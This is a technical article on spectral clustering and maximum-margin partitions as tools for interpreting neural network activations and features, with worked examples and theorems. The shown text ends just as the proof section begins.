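# Spectral clustering of neural network internals and the maximum-margin partition

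## Spectral clustering and why its clusters need an interpretation

Spectral clustering is a family of methods for sorting items into groups. A researcher measures how similar each pair of items is, uses these similarities as the edge weights of a graph, and finds the groups from a few eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. The idea dates from 1973. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes how several fields rediscovered it before it became popular in machine learning after 2000. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, have used it to group the internal states and components of those networks.

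Suppose a researcher runs a language model over ten thousand sentences, records the model's internal state for each, and uses spectral clustering to divide the states into eight clusters. One cluster holds mostly computer code, another holds mostly French, and a third has no obvious theme. These groups might reflect structure in the model, or they might be a product of the clustering method. The number of clusters is not evidence either way, because the researcher chose it. The code and French clusters are only weak evidence about the model, because the sentences already differed in that way and clustering the raw text might have produced the same groups. To interpret the clusters further, the researcher needs to know what the method optimises.

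### The items

A neural network is a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. An *activation* is the vector, often with thousands of entries, that a layer produces for one input or one token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can record activations at several places in a language model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish the residual stream, a running sum to which every block adds its output, from the hidden values inside the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. A *neuron* is one coordinate of the vector of hidden values in an MLP block.

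Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, almost at right angles to the others. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites each activation $x$ as

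$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i ,$$

where the $w_i$ are directions from a large dictionary, $b$ is a constant vector, and the strengths $f_i(x)$ are mostly zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. Each direction $w_i$ is a *learned feature*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance.

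It is still unsettled whether learned features are better units than neurons. On a test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost completely, roughly as few units as were needed with SAE features. The researcher therefore has to choose what to cluster before starting, and activations, neurons and features each give a different graph.

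### The algorithm

Given $n$ items with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a number $k$ of clusters, the standard procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute the similarity matrix $A$, with entries $A_{ij} = \exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/\sigma^2)$. The kernel scale $\sigma$ sets the distance over which similarity fades: two items at distance $\sigma$ have similarity 0.37, and at $3\sigma$ about 0.0001.
2. Compute the degree matrix $D$, which is zero off the diagonal and has the row sums of $A$ on it.
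3. Form the graph Laplacian $L = D - A$, or its normalised version $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$.
4. Find the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as the columns of a matrix with $n$ rows.
5. Take row $i$ as the new coordinates of item $i$, and run k-means on the rows. K-means places $k$ centres and assigns each point to the nearest, so as to make the total squared distance small.

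The version in *On Spectral Clustering*, by Ng, Jordan and Weiss, sets the diagonal of $A$ to zero, which removes self-edges (the similarity of each item to itself). Self-edges cancel out of $D - A$ but change the normalised Laplacian. This version also rescales each row of the eigenvector matrix to length one before the k-means step.

K-means can only divide space into convex regions, so running it on the original vectors, though simpler, would fail on data such as a ring of points inside a larger ring. Ng and colleagues showed that in the new coordinates two such rings become two tight clumps, which k-means separates easily.

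### What the eigenvectors approximate

A partition of the graph cuts every edge that runs between different groups. Write $\mathrm{cut}(C, \bar C)$ for the total weight of the edges between a group $C$ and everything outside it. Minimising the cut alone is easy to do and usually useless, because the cheapest cut tends to slice off one isolated point. Two corrected criteria divide each group's cut by a measure of the group's size:

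$$\mathrm{RatioCut} = \sum_{l=1}^k \frac{\mathrm{cut}(C_l, \bar C_l)}{|C_l|}, \qquad \mathrm{Ncut} = \sum_{l=1}^k \frac{\mathrm{cut}(C_l, \bar C_l)}{\mathrm{vol}(C_l)} .$$

Here $|C_l|$ is the number of items in the group and $\mathrm{vol}(C_l)$ is the sum of their degrees. Shi and Malik (2000) introduced the second criterion, the normalised cut, in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*. The correction makes minimising either criterion exactly NP-hard, which means that a fast general algorithm for it would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Shi and Malik include a proof by Papadimitriou that normalised cut remains NP-hard even on graphs laid out as grids.

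Spectral clustering gets round this by solving an easier problem. Everything rests on one identity, which holds for any vector $u$ with an entry for each item:

$$u^\top L u = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2 .$$

(Expanding the square gives squared terms that add up to $\sum_i D_{ii} u_i^2$ and cross terms that add up to $-\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} u_i u_j$.) The right-hand side is small when very similar items have nearly equal entries in $u$.

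We can encode a split into two groups, $C$ and $\bar C$, as a vector $u$ with $u_i = \sqrt{|\bar C|/|C|}$ for items in $C$ and $u_i = -\sqrt{|C|/|\bar C|}$ for items in $\bar C$. Pairs on the same side contribute nothing to the sum. Each cut edge contributes its weight times the squared difference of the two values, and that squared difference equals $n/|C| + n/|\bar C|$. Therefore $u^\top L u = n \cdot \mathrm{RatioCut}$. The entries of $u$ also sum to zero, and their squares sum to $n$.

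Minimising ratio cut thus means minimising $u^\top L u$ over these two-valued vectors. The relaxation keeps the two conditions on the sums but lets the entries take any real values. By the Rayleigh–Ritz theorem, the minimiser is then the eigenvector of $L$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue. (The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector is constant.) The same approach to normalised cut, with volumes in place of counts, leads to $Lu = \lambda D u$, whose solutions are the eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian multiplied by $D^{-1/2}$. For $k > 2$ groups, there is one indicator vector per group, and the relaxed solution is the first $k$ eigenvectors.

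In general, there is no guarantee that the approximation is good. Von Luxburg cites Guattery and Miller's "cockroach" graph, a ladder of $4m$ vertices with some of the rungs missing. The best balanced cut goes across the ladder and severs 2 edges, but unnormalised spectral clustering always cuts lengthwise and severs $m$, so its ratio cut is $m/2$ times that of the best cut. The relaxation is still appealing, partly because it turns the problem into routine linear algebra.

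### Two triangles

A graph small enough to solve by hand shows the method at work. Let vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle with edges of weight 1, let 4, 5 and 6 form another, and put an edge of weight 0.1 between 3 and 4. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3 and 3.136. The second eigenvector, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, is

$$(1,\; 1,\; 0.94,\; -0.94,\; -1,\; -1),$$

and its signs separate the triangles. The ratio cut of this split is $0.1/3 + 0.1/3 = 0.067$. The eigenvalue comes out slightly lower, at 0.064, because the relaxed problem allows vectors that correspond to no partition, such as this one.

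The normalised cut is $0.1/6.1 + 0.1/6.1 = 0.033$. This is the sum of two chances for a walker who moves at random along the edges, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, a walker in either triangle has a 1.6% chance of crossing to the other at the next step.

Adding an outlier, a seventh vertex joined to vertex 6 by an edge of weight 0.04, makes the criteria select different partitions. Minimum cut and ratio cut both separate the outlier, with a ratio cut value of 0.047 against 0.058 for separating the triangles. Normalised cut still separates the triangles, with a value of 0.033 against 1.003 for removing the outlier, because the outlier's only edge accounts for its entire volume. But if every vertex has a self-edge of weight 1, the value the kernel assigns at distance zero, the normalised cut value for removing the outlier drops to 0.041. Separating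 the triangles still gives the lower value, 0.021, but only by a factor of two, so this seemingly minor choice removes most of the protection against outliers.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The same identity explains why the number of small eigenvalues indicates the number of clusters. If $Lu = 0$, then $\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2 = 0$, and since no term is negative, every term is zero. So $u$ has equal entries at any two vertices joined by an edge, which makes it constant along every path and hence on every connected component. Conversely, the indicator vector of each component satisfies $Lu = 0$. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of connected components.

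With the exponential kernel above, no similarity is exactly zero, so the graph has one component and one zero eigenvalue. Well-separated groups instead produce eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump. The usual rule is to choose $k$ so that the first $k$ eigenvalues are small and the next is much larger. In the two-triangle graph, the second eigenvalue is 0.064 and the third is 3, so the rule gives $k = 2$.

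The gap also matters for stability. The Davis–Kahan theorem compares the space spanned by the eigenvectors of the real graph with the corresponding space for an ideal graph with no edges between groups. The sine of the angle between the two spaces is at most the size of the disturbance divided by the gap. For the two triangles, the bound is about 0.07 and the true value is 0.03. Only the space as a whole is stable, though. Ng and colleagues caution against interpreting individual eigenvectors, because a tiny change in the data can rotate them into one another when their eigenvalues nearly coincide. The same caution applies to reading each eigenvector as a separate concept in a network.

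The rule works best when the clusters are already easy to see. von Luxburg drew samples from a mixture of four bell curves on a line and then widened the curves. There was a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue when the curves were narrow, but no gap when they were wide and overlapping. In the overlapping case, even a person looking at the histogram could not have said how many clusters there were.

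The algorithm returns $k$ clusters even when the graph has no clear division. Take six vertices in a row, each joined to the next by an edge of weight 1. Nothing distinguishes the middle edge from its neighbours, yet the second eigenvector is $(1, 0.73, 0.27, -0.27, -0.73, -1)$, and its signs again separate vertices 1, 2 and 3 from 4, 5 and 6. Its entries change gradually, whereas those for the triangles changed in a step, and the first four eigenvalues (0, 0.27, 1, 2) rise without a clear jump. *Clustering* (2018) uses a similar row of points to show that keeping close items together can conflict with keeping dissimilar items apart. Shi and Malik found eigenvectors with gradually changing entries in photographs and discarded them because many different splitting points would have worked about equally well. If a researcher publishes only the cluster labels, readers can't tell whether the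 graph was a row or a pair of triangles.

The kernel scale $\sigma$ raises a similar worry. Von Luxburg reports that results can be quite sensitive to it and that the rules of thumb for choosing it have no firm theoretical basis. Ng and colleagues suggest trying many values and keeping the one that gives the tightest clusters in the new coordinates. This is a sensible way to tune the algorithm, but because $\sigma$ was chosen to make the clusters tight, their tightness is weak evidence that the data had clusters.

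### Two claims about a cluster

Someone who reports a cluster may be making either of two claims. The first is that the partition is the best, or close to the best, by a stated criterion, such as having the lowest normalised cut for a given kernel, $\sigma$ and $k$. One can prove or check this without knowing where the data came from. The second is that the partition matches something the network computes, for instance that later layers treat activations in one group differently from the rest.

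An optimal split may correspond to nothing in particular, as in the row of six vertices. A meaningful distinction may also fail to produce separate clusters. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives the example of an attitude survey in which male and female are meaningful categories of people, but the answers of men and women may not differ noticeably, let alone form separate clusters. A network could likewise depend on a distinction that takes up so little of the activation vector that it barely affects distances.

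The second claim isn't always necessary. Hennig separates "realist" aims, where the researcher wants to discover a structure that is really there, from "constructive" ones, where the researcher wants to divide the data usefully. Someone who only wants to browse a few million learned features by topic has a constructive aim and can use any convenient grouping. Interpretability researchers usually want to discover real structure, and Hennig argues that data alone cannot reveal it. The researcher also has to decide what would count as real and how it would show in the measurements.

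Theorems about clustering are relevant only to the first claim. Hofmeyr (2018), in *Connecting Spectral Clustering to Maximum Margins and Level Sets*, proved that as $\sigma$ shrinks, spectral clustering approaches the partition with the widest gap between groups. Von Luxburg and Ben-David, in *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering*, require any method's clusters to reflect the source of the data rather than accidents of sampling. Other theorems address this requirement by describing what happens as the sample grows. For a language model, however, the source of the data includes the researcher's choice of text. The assumptions in these theorems are about distances, kernels and probability densities, so they would apply equally to other kinds of data, such as measurements of flowers.

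Evidence for the second claim has to come from the network. For single features, Templeton and colleagues checked whether the supposed concept was reliably present when the feature was active, and whether changing the feature's strength changed the model's output to match. But they concede that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features capture what the model computes, and the same uncertainty applies to a cluster of such features. If a theorem shows that a partition is the one with the widest gap, researchers at least have a definite question to test, which is whether the network uses that gap.

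## What a maximum-margin partition is

The literature uses the word *margin* for at least three measures of the gap between groups: the distance between the closest two items in different clusters, the distance from a flat boundary to the nearest item, and a distance in a transformed space that the similarity function defines. A partition can be the best possible by one of these measures and do badly by another. Hofmeyr's theorem about shrinking σ uses the first measure.

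### Spacing and single linkage

Laber and Murtinho (2024), in *Optimization of Inter-group Criteria for Clustering with Minimum Size Constraints*, call this distance the minimum spacing of a partition:

$$\mathrm{spacing}(C_1,\dots,C_k) = \min_{i \neq j}\; \min_{x \in C_i,\; y \in C_j} \|x-y\| .$$

The *maximum-margin partition* is the division into $k$ clusters with the largest spacing. There are too many partitions to check one by one, but an algorithm called *single linkage* finds the best one directly. It starts with each item in its own cluster, repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other, and stops when $k$ clusters remain.

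The minimum spanning tree gives the same clusters. A spanning tree connects all $n$ items with $n-1$ edges and no loops, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm builds it by going through the pairs of items from nearest to farthest and adding an edge whenever earlier edges don't already connect the pair. Each added edge is one merger of single linkage, so stopping at $k$ clusters gives the same result as deleting the $k-1$ longest edges of the finished tree.

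The proof that this maximises the spacing is short, and lecture notes from Virginia Tech use the same argument. Let $d^*$ be the length of the shortest deleted edge.

1. The spacing of the single-linkage partition is $d^*$. It can't be larger, because the deleted edge joins two different clusters. Suppose it were smaller, so that two items in different clusters were less than $d^*$ apart. The tree path between them contains a deleted edge, of length at least $d^*$. Swapping that edge for the direct one would give a shorter spanning tree, which is impossible.
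2. No other partition into $k$ clusters does better. Any other partition must separate two items $p$ and $q$ that single linkage put together. (Otherwise each single-linkage cluster would lie inside one of its clusters, and since both partitions have $k$ clusters, they would be identical.) The tree path from $p$ to $q$ uses only edges that were kept, none longer than $d^*$. At least one of those edges crosses between clusters of the other partition, so its spacing is at most $d^*$.

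If no two distances are equal, the kept edges are all strictly shorter than $d^*$ and the maximum-margin partition is unique. Ties can produce odd alternatives. In the smallest version of an example by Laber and Murtinho, two columns of points are a large distance $D$ apart. One column has points at heights 1, 2 and 3, and the other at heights 1 and 2. For $k=3$, single linkage separates the columns and then cuts either one, which gives a spacing of 1. Grouping the points by height also gives a spacing of 1, even though two of the clusters contain points $D$ apart. Laber and Murtinho proved that single linkage also maximises a stricter criterion, the total length of the shortest tree connecting the clusters. This length is $1+D$ for single linkage and 2 for the grouping by height.

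Connecting the most similar items first gives the same partition at every kernel scale σ, whereas the output of spectral clustering can change a great deal with σ. Zhu, Guralnik and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Properties of the Single Linkage Hierarchical Clustering Estimator*, point out that the minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, so any strictly increasing function of distance gives the same tree. The Gaussian similarity $A_{ij}$ from the standard procedure decreases with distance at every σ, so changing σ does not change the order in which items are connected.

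### The margin of a hyperplane

Most people in machine learning know the word margin from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates items with two kinds of label using the flat boundary, or hyperplane, that is farthest from the nearest item. That distance is the *hyperplane margin*. In *Maximum Margin Clustering*, Xu, Neufeld and colleagues turned this into a clustering method by dropping the labels. They look for the labelling that would give an SVM trained on it the largest margin.

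Without further constraints, the problem has a useless solution, because putting every item in the same class makes the margin unbounded. Even when that is ruled out, the widest margin often separates a single outlier from everything else. Xu and colleagues therefore limit the difference in size between the two classes. They also use a soft margin, which allows some items on the wrong side with a penalty, and they force the hyperplane through the origin because the problem is otherwise not convex. Searching over labellings is still hard, so they relax the problem to a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve. As a result, their algorithm only approximately maximises the margin.

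Hofmeyr, Pavlidis and Eckley (2017) linked spectral clustering to this margin in *Minimum Spectral Connectivity Projection Pursuit*. Their method first projects the items onto a line, so that a unit vector $v$ turns each item $x_i$ into the single number $v^\top x_i$. It then picks the $v$ for which the graph of these numbers has the lowest second eigenvalue $\lambda_2$, so that the two sides are as weakly connected as possible. They proved that as σ tends to 0, the best $v$ tends to the direction perpendicular to the maximum-margin hyperplane, for both the ordinary and the normalised Laplacian.

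The argument uses the largest gap $M$ between neighbouring numbers on the line. A hyperplane perpendicular to $v$ has its largest margin, $M/2$, in the middle of that gap. Hofmeyr and colleagues bounded $\lambda_2$ above and below by quantities that depend essentially on the similarity at distance $M$. When $\sigma$ is small, this similarity is much smaller for even a slightly wider gap. Suppose the largest gap is 1 along one direction and 1.1 along another. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the similarity across the wider gap is less than a billionth of that across the narrower one, which outweighs any other difference between the two directions.

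Several conditions matter:

- The similarity function $s$ must satisfy $s((1+\epsilon)t)/s(t) \to 0$ as $t \to \infty$, for every $\epsilon > 0$. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels do, but kernels that decay like a power of distance don't.
- The maximum-margin hyperplane must be unique.
- The theorem is about the global minimum of $\lambda_2$, while the algorithm that Hofmeyr and colleagues propose can only guarantee a local one.

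Outliers are a problem here too. The theorem holds for ordinary distances, but the hyperplane it leads to may separate a single stray point from the rest. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore also prove a version that uses a modified distance to keep the boundary within a chosen central region.

This theorem is different from the one for spectral clustering in the full space. On a line, the two kinds of margin agree, because splitting at the widest gap gives both the largest spacing (the smallest distance between items in different clusters) and the largest hyperplane margin. In more dimensions, they can differ. If a hyperplane with margin $m$ separates two clusters, any two items on opposite sides are at least $2m$ apart, so the spacing is at least $2m$. But a large spacing doesn't guarantee that any hyperplane separates the clusters.

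### Two rings

Suppose 12 points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and 36 on a concentric circle of radius 3, with an outer point directly beyond each inner point. Neighbours on the inner ring are 0.518 apart, neighbours on the outer ring are 0.523 apart, and the closest points on different rings are 2 apart. The minimum spanning tree runs around each ring and connects the two rings with one edge of length 2. Deleting that edge gives the maximum-margin partition for $k=2$, which is the two rings.

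No straight line separates the rings, because one lies inside the other. The line with the largest hyperplane margin, 0.259, goes through the common centre and midway between neighbouring points, cutting both rings in half. (Six lines tie for this margin by symmetry, so the projection theorem strictly applies only to a slightly irregular version of the example.) Each side has 6 inner points and 18 outer ones, so the side a point is on gives no information about which ring it belongs to.

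| | Rings apart | Cut through the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 2 | 0.518 |
| Largest hyperplane margin | none exists | 0.259 |

This matters for interpretability because many of its tools are designed to find directions. A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of the entries of an activation. The weights define a direction, and the threshold defines a hyperplane. On the two rings, the best linear probe for "inner or outer" is right for 36 of the 48 points, which is no better than always answering "outer". A spacing partition of activations may be as real as these rings and still have no direction that a probe could find, or that a researcher could add to an activation to move it from one cluster to the other.

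A successful probe doesn't imply a gap either. The property it detects might vary smoothly along a direction, with items at every value. Activations also have thousands of dimensions, and if there are no more items than dimensions, then (barring exact coincidences) every possible division of the items into two groups has a hyperplane that separates them. Finding a separating direction is then no evidence for a cluster, and one would have to look at the size of the margin or test the direction on new items.

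### Margins in a transformed space

The rings become easy to separate with a flat boundary if each point gets a third coordinate equal to its squared distance from the centre. The inner ring then sits at height 1 and the outer ring at height 9, and a horizontal plane at height 5 passes between them. Kernel methods do this kind of thing implicitly. For the Gaussian similarity, there is a map that sends each item $x_i$ to a vector $X_i$ in an infinite-dimensional space such that $A_{ij} = X_i^\top X_j$. (The usual name is *feature space*, which has nothing to do with the learned features of a sparse autoencoder.)

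Xu and colleagues tested maximum-margin clustering in such a space. On a two-dimensional set called Circles, maximum-margin clustering and spectral clustering made no errors, while k-means misclassified 50% of the points. On a harder set called Joined Circles, the error rates were 1% for maximum-margin clustering, 24% for spectral clustering and 50% for k-means. On photographs of two people's faces, the rates were 0%, 16.7% and 24.4%, in the same order. Xu and colleagues chose the kernel width that best suited spectral clustering, so the comparison was fair to it in that respect. But the artificial sets had only 80 points each, and maximum-margin clustering had extra information in its class-balance limit, which may have helped it.

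Rahimi and Recht, in *Clustering with Normalized Cuts is Clustering with a Hyperplane*, showed that the usual relaxation of normalised cut is itself a search for a hyperplane in the transformed space. Let $\beta$ be the unit normal of a hyperplane through the origin, and $d_i$ the degree of item $i$. Up to a constant factor, the relaxation maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{(\beta^\top X_i)^2}{d_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \beta^\top X_i = 0 .$$

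The term $\beta^\top X_i$ is the signed distance of item $i$ from the hyperplane, and its sign gives the cluster. These signs match those of the eigenvector that the relaxation uses. The result holds at any σ, without taking a limit. It requires self-edges, which give the similarity matrix its diagonal entries $X_i^\top X_i = 1$. Without them the diagonal is zero, and the matrix can't be a table of inner products between vectors.

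This "gap" is a weighted average over all items, whereas an SVM margin depends only on the items nearest the boundary. The weights are also larger for items far from the mean. An item with 50 near-identical neighbours has a degree of about 50, while an isolated one has a degree of about 1 from its self-edge, so the isolated item counts about 50 times as much. Rahimi and Recht found that they could shift the boundary between two clusters as far as they liked by sliding one outlier along an axis, and that normalised cut sometimes split a long cluster across the middle. Giving every item equal weight fixed both examples, though several outliers together could still move the boundary. They also wrote down an SVM-style version that uses only the nearest items, but without labels the problem isn't convex, and they didn't solve it.

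*Multiway Spectral Clustering* (Zhang and Jordan, 2008) proves a similar result for more than two clusters, using $k-1$ hyperplanes for $k$ clusters. Each item's spectral coordinates are its signed distances to these hyperplanes, and one can assign the item to the cluster with the largest coordinate, or to the last cluster if all of them are negative. The transformed space is different, though. Its inner products come from the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian, and distances in it are related to how long a random walk on the graph takes to get from one item to another and back. The solution determines the hyperplanes only up to a rotation, so an individual hyperplane has no fixed meaning until a further step picks the rotation that best fits a partition.

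A margin in a transformed space can differ greatly from the gap between the original vectors. In the Gaussian case, the squared distance between two transformed items is $2 - 2A_{ij}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, neighbours on the inner ring are 1.15 apart after the transformation, and the closest points on different rings are 1.41 apart. The gap between the rings was nearly four times the distance between neighbours in the original space, but is only 1.2 times that distance in the transformed space. As $\sigma$ shrinks further, the distance between every pair of items approaches $\sqrt 2$. The results of Rahimi and Recht and of Zhang and Jordan therefore do not show that spectral clustering finds the largest spacing, which needs a separate proof about the limit of small $\sigma$.

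### Where single linkage goes wrong

The maximum-margin partition is the single-linkage partition, so it has all of single linkage's faults. The most serious is *chaining*, in which a thin trail of items joins two groups that are otherwise far apart. For example, suppose we add three points to the two rings, at distances 1.5, 2 and 2.5 from the centre, along a line from an inner point to an outer one. No step along this bridge is longer than 0.5, so the longest edges in the tree are now those around the outer ring. The best partition into two clusters therefore cuts off an arc of that ring and leaves everything else together. These 3 points, out of 51, reduce the largest possible spacing from 2 to 0.523.

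Outliers cause the opposite problem. If we remove the bridge and put one point 3 units outside the outer ring, single linkage with $k=2$ separates that point from all the others. It recovers the rings at $k=3$, but with a hundred such outliers we would need $k=102$. Laber and Murtinho saw many such tiny clusters when they ran single linkage on real data.

Bailly-Bechet, Bradde and colleagues (2009) give an example in *Clustering with shallow trees*, using genetic data from 269 people in four populations: Yoruba from Nigeria, Utah residents of European ancestry, Han Chinese and Japanese. As they varied the distance threshold, single linkage broke up the Yoruba group before it separated the Chinese from the Japanese. A method that also builds a tree, but limits its depth to five, recovered the four populations with one person misplaced. The distances evidently contained the information needed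 to identify the populations, but the largest gaps were a poor guide to them.

One remedy is to require at least $L$ items in every cluster. Laber and Murtinho proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always meet this requirement and come within even a polynomial factor of the best spacing. If clusters may be slightly smaller than $L$, a fast algorithm can achieve spacing at least as large as that of the best partition under the strict requirement. It runs single linkage part of the way, then packs the resulting pieces into $k$ clusters of adequate size. The packing ignores where the pieces are, so a cluster may contain fragments from opposite ends of the data. This is allowed because spacing puts no limit on distances *within* a cluster.

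### The case for single linkage

Theorists keep returning to single linkage despite these faults, partly because of an impossibility theorem by Jon Kleinberg from 2002. Kleinberg asked for three properties. Scale invariance means that multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change the partition. Richness means that every partition is the output for some set of distances. Consistency means that shrinking distances within clusters and stretching those between them doesn't change the partition. No method that returns a single partition has all three. Single linkage can have any two, depending on the rule for when to stop. For example, stopping at a fixed number of clusters $k$ satisfies scale invariance and consistency but not richness.

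For methods that return the whole hierarchy of mergers, however, Carlsson and Mémoli (2010) proved in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods* that only single linkage satisfies their axioms. Zhu and colleagues found a simpler characterisation. Single linkage replaces the distance between two items with the longest step that cannot be avoided when moving between them from item to item. On the original rings, this new distance is 0.523 between opposite points of the outer ring, whose ordinary distance is 6, and 2 between any two points on different rings. Among operations that turn distances into a hierarchy in this way, single linkage is the only one that never increases a distance, changes nothing if applied a second time, and never gives smaller outputs for larger inputs.

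More recent work weakens the claim to uniqueness. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, adapted Kleinberg's properties to hierarchies and also required that relabelling the items make no difference. Single linkage satisfies all of these properties if it merges tied clusters all at once, while complete, average, Ward, centroid and median linkage fail. But uncountably many other methods also satisfy them, and some of those methods contradict each other. The axioms are therefore a good reason to prefer single linkage to the other classic methods, but a much weaker reason to think that its clusters are the right ones.

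Zhu and colleagues also defend single linkage as stable, and suggest that chaining may matter less if small errors in the distances are allowed for. This stability applies to the hierarchy. If no distance changes by more than $\epsilon$, the distance at which clusters merge changes by at most $\epsilon$. A partition with fixed $k$ is not stable in this way. In the rings with the bridge, all the outer edges are equally long, so moving the points by a thousandth of a unit determines which two are longest. The arc that single linkage cuts off can then have anywhere from 1 to 35 points.

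## Why a shrinking kernel scale gives the maximum-margin partition

Single linkage returns the same partition at every kernel scale σ, but spectral clustering doesn't, so in general the two can agree only in a limit, which is σ → 0 with the items held fixed. As with projections onto a line, this is because similarity falls so steeply with distance when σ is small that the shortest edges a partition cuts account for almost all of its objective value.

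If spectral clustering minimised the ratio cut exactly, it would be easy to prove that it finds the maximum-margin partition as σ shrinks. Write $K(t/\sigma)$ for the similarity at distance $t$, and take a partition whose spacing (the smallest distance between clusters) is $\Delta$. It cuts at least one edge of weight $K(\Delta/\sigma)$ and none heavier, and every cluster has between 1 and $n$ members, so its ratio cut lies between $K(\Delta/\sigma)/n$ and $nk\,K(\Delta/\sigma)$. Cluster sizes and the number of cut edges can therefore change the ratio cut by a factor of at most $n^2k$, which doesn't depend on σ. Even slightly wider spacing reduces $K(\Delta/\sigma)$ by more than this factor once σ is small enough.

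But spectral clustering solves a relaxed problem, and on some graphs, such as the cockroach graph, the relaxed solution is far from the best cut. Hofmeyr proved that in this limit the relaxed solution still gives the maximum-margin partition.

### The theorem

The full statement is in the version that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2020, as Theorems 12, 14 and 15. (The 2018 preprint has the same results with the same constants, but calls them lemmas.) It involves two distances. One is the spacing $\Delta$. The other measures how well each cluster holds together. A set is *connected at distance r* if no division of it into two parts leaves them more than $r$ apart, or equivalently if one can get from any item to any other in steps no longer than $r$. Let $r$ be the smallest distance at which every cluster is connected. The theorem requires

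$$\delta = \Delta - r > 0 ,$$

so the clusters must be further from each other than the longest step needed inside any of them.

The kernel must be positive, must not increase with distance, and must decay fast enough that, for some constants $A, \alpha > 0$, $K(x)/K(y) \le A\exp(-(x-y)^\alpha)$ whenever $x \ge y \ge 0$. The Gaussian kernel satisfies this with $A=1$ and $\alpha=2$, because $x^2-y^2 \ge (x-y)^2$. A kernel such as $1/(1+t^2)$ decays too slowly. As σ shrinks, the ratio of its values at $\Delta$ and $r$ tends to $(r/\Delta)^2$ instead of zero, so its value across the wider gap never becomes negligible compared with its value across the narrower one.

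For the unnormalised Laplacian and a Gaussian kernel, Theorem 12 reads as follows. Let $U$ be the matrix whose columns are the first $k$ eigenvectors, so that its row $U_i$ holds the new coordinates of item $i$. Choose a number $z$ with $n^{z-15} \ge 81k^{15}$, and suppose that

$$\sigma < \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{(z/3)\ln n}} .$$

Then

- two items in the same cluster have rows at most $\sqrt{k}\; n^{-(z-9)/6}$ apart;
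- two items in different clusters have rows at least $\sqrt{2/n} - 6k^{9/8} n^{-(z-15)/24}$ apart.

A smaller σ allows a larger $z$. As σ tends to zero, each cluster therefore contracts to a point, while different clusters stay at least about $\sqrt{2/n}$ apart. (For the proof to go through, the 81 should be 729. This makes no difference in practice, because the second bound is still negative at that value of $z$ and only becomes useful at much larger ones.)

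K-means, or any other sensible method, should then find the clusters easily. Hofmeyr's proof uses k-centres, which minimises the largest distance from a point to its nearest centre, because a fast algorithm for it always comes within a factor of two of the optimum. The best k-means solution is also correct once the contraction has gone far enough. If the clusters have diameter at most $a$ and are at least $b$ apart, the sum of squared distances to the group means is at most $na^2$ for the right partition. Any other partition into $k$ groups puts two items from different clusters together, and that pair alone adds at least $b^2/2$ to the sum.

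### Reading δ off the spanning tree

Let $\ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \ge \dots$ be the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, from longest to shortest. The maximum-margin partition deletes the $k-1$ longest edges, and its spacing is the shortest of these, so $\Delta = \ell_{k-1}$. Inside the clusters, the remaining tree edges connect all the items in steps no longer than $\ell_k$. No smaller step would do, since cutting the cluster at that edge leaves two parts exactly $\ell_k$ apart. So $r = \ell_k$, and

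$$\delta = \ell_{k-1} - \ell_k .$$

No other partition into $k$ clusters can satisfy the theorem's condition. By the argument that proved single linkage optimal, any other partition has a spacing of at most $\ell_k$. It also puts items from two different single-linkage clusters in the same cluster. Those two single-linkage clusters are at least $\ell_{k-1}$ apart, so connecting the items requires a step at least that long. Therefore $\Delta - r$ is zero or negative.

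For the two rings in the earlier example, the two longest tree edges are 2 and 0.523, so $\delta = 1.477$ for $k=2$. Once a bridge of three points joins the rings, the longest edges are those around the outer ring, which are all equal, so $\delta = 0$ and the theorem does not apply.

Exact ties like this are rare in real data, and Hofmeyr notes that $\delta$ is positive with probability one for a sample from a continuous distribution. The theorem is therefore very general, but satisfying its condition doesn't show that the data contains clusters. A row of points with slightly irregular spacing satisfies it for every $k$, with a tiny $\delta$.

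The published paper's opening summary can mislead because it defines a cluster's connecting distance as the largest distance from any item to its nearest neighbour in the cluster. By that definition, the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 would form a cluster with connecting distance 1, although getting from 1 to 10 takes a step of 9. The theorems and proofs use the stricter definition given above.

### The proof

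The argument shows first that the eigenvectors have little energy, second that this forces the items in each cluster together, and third that different clusters then cannot coincide.

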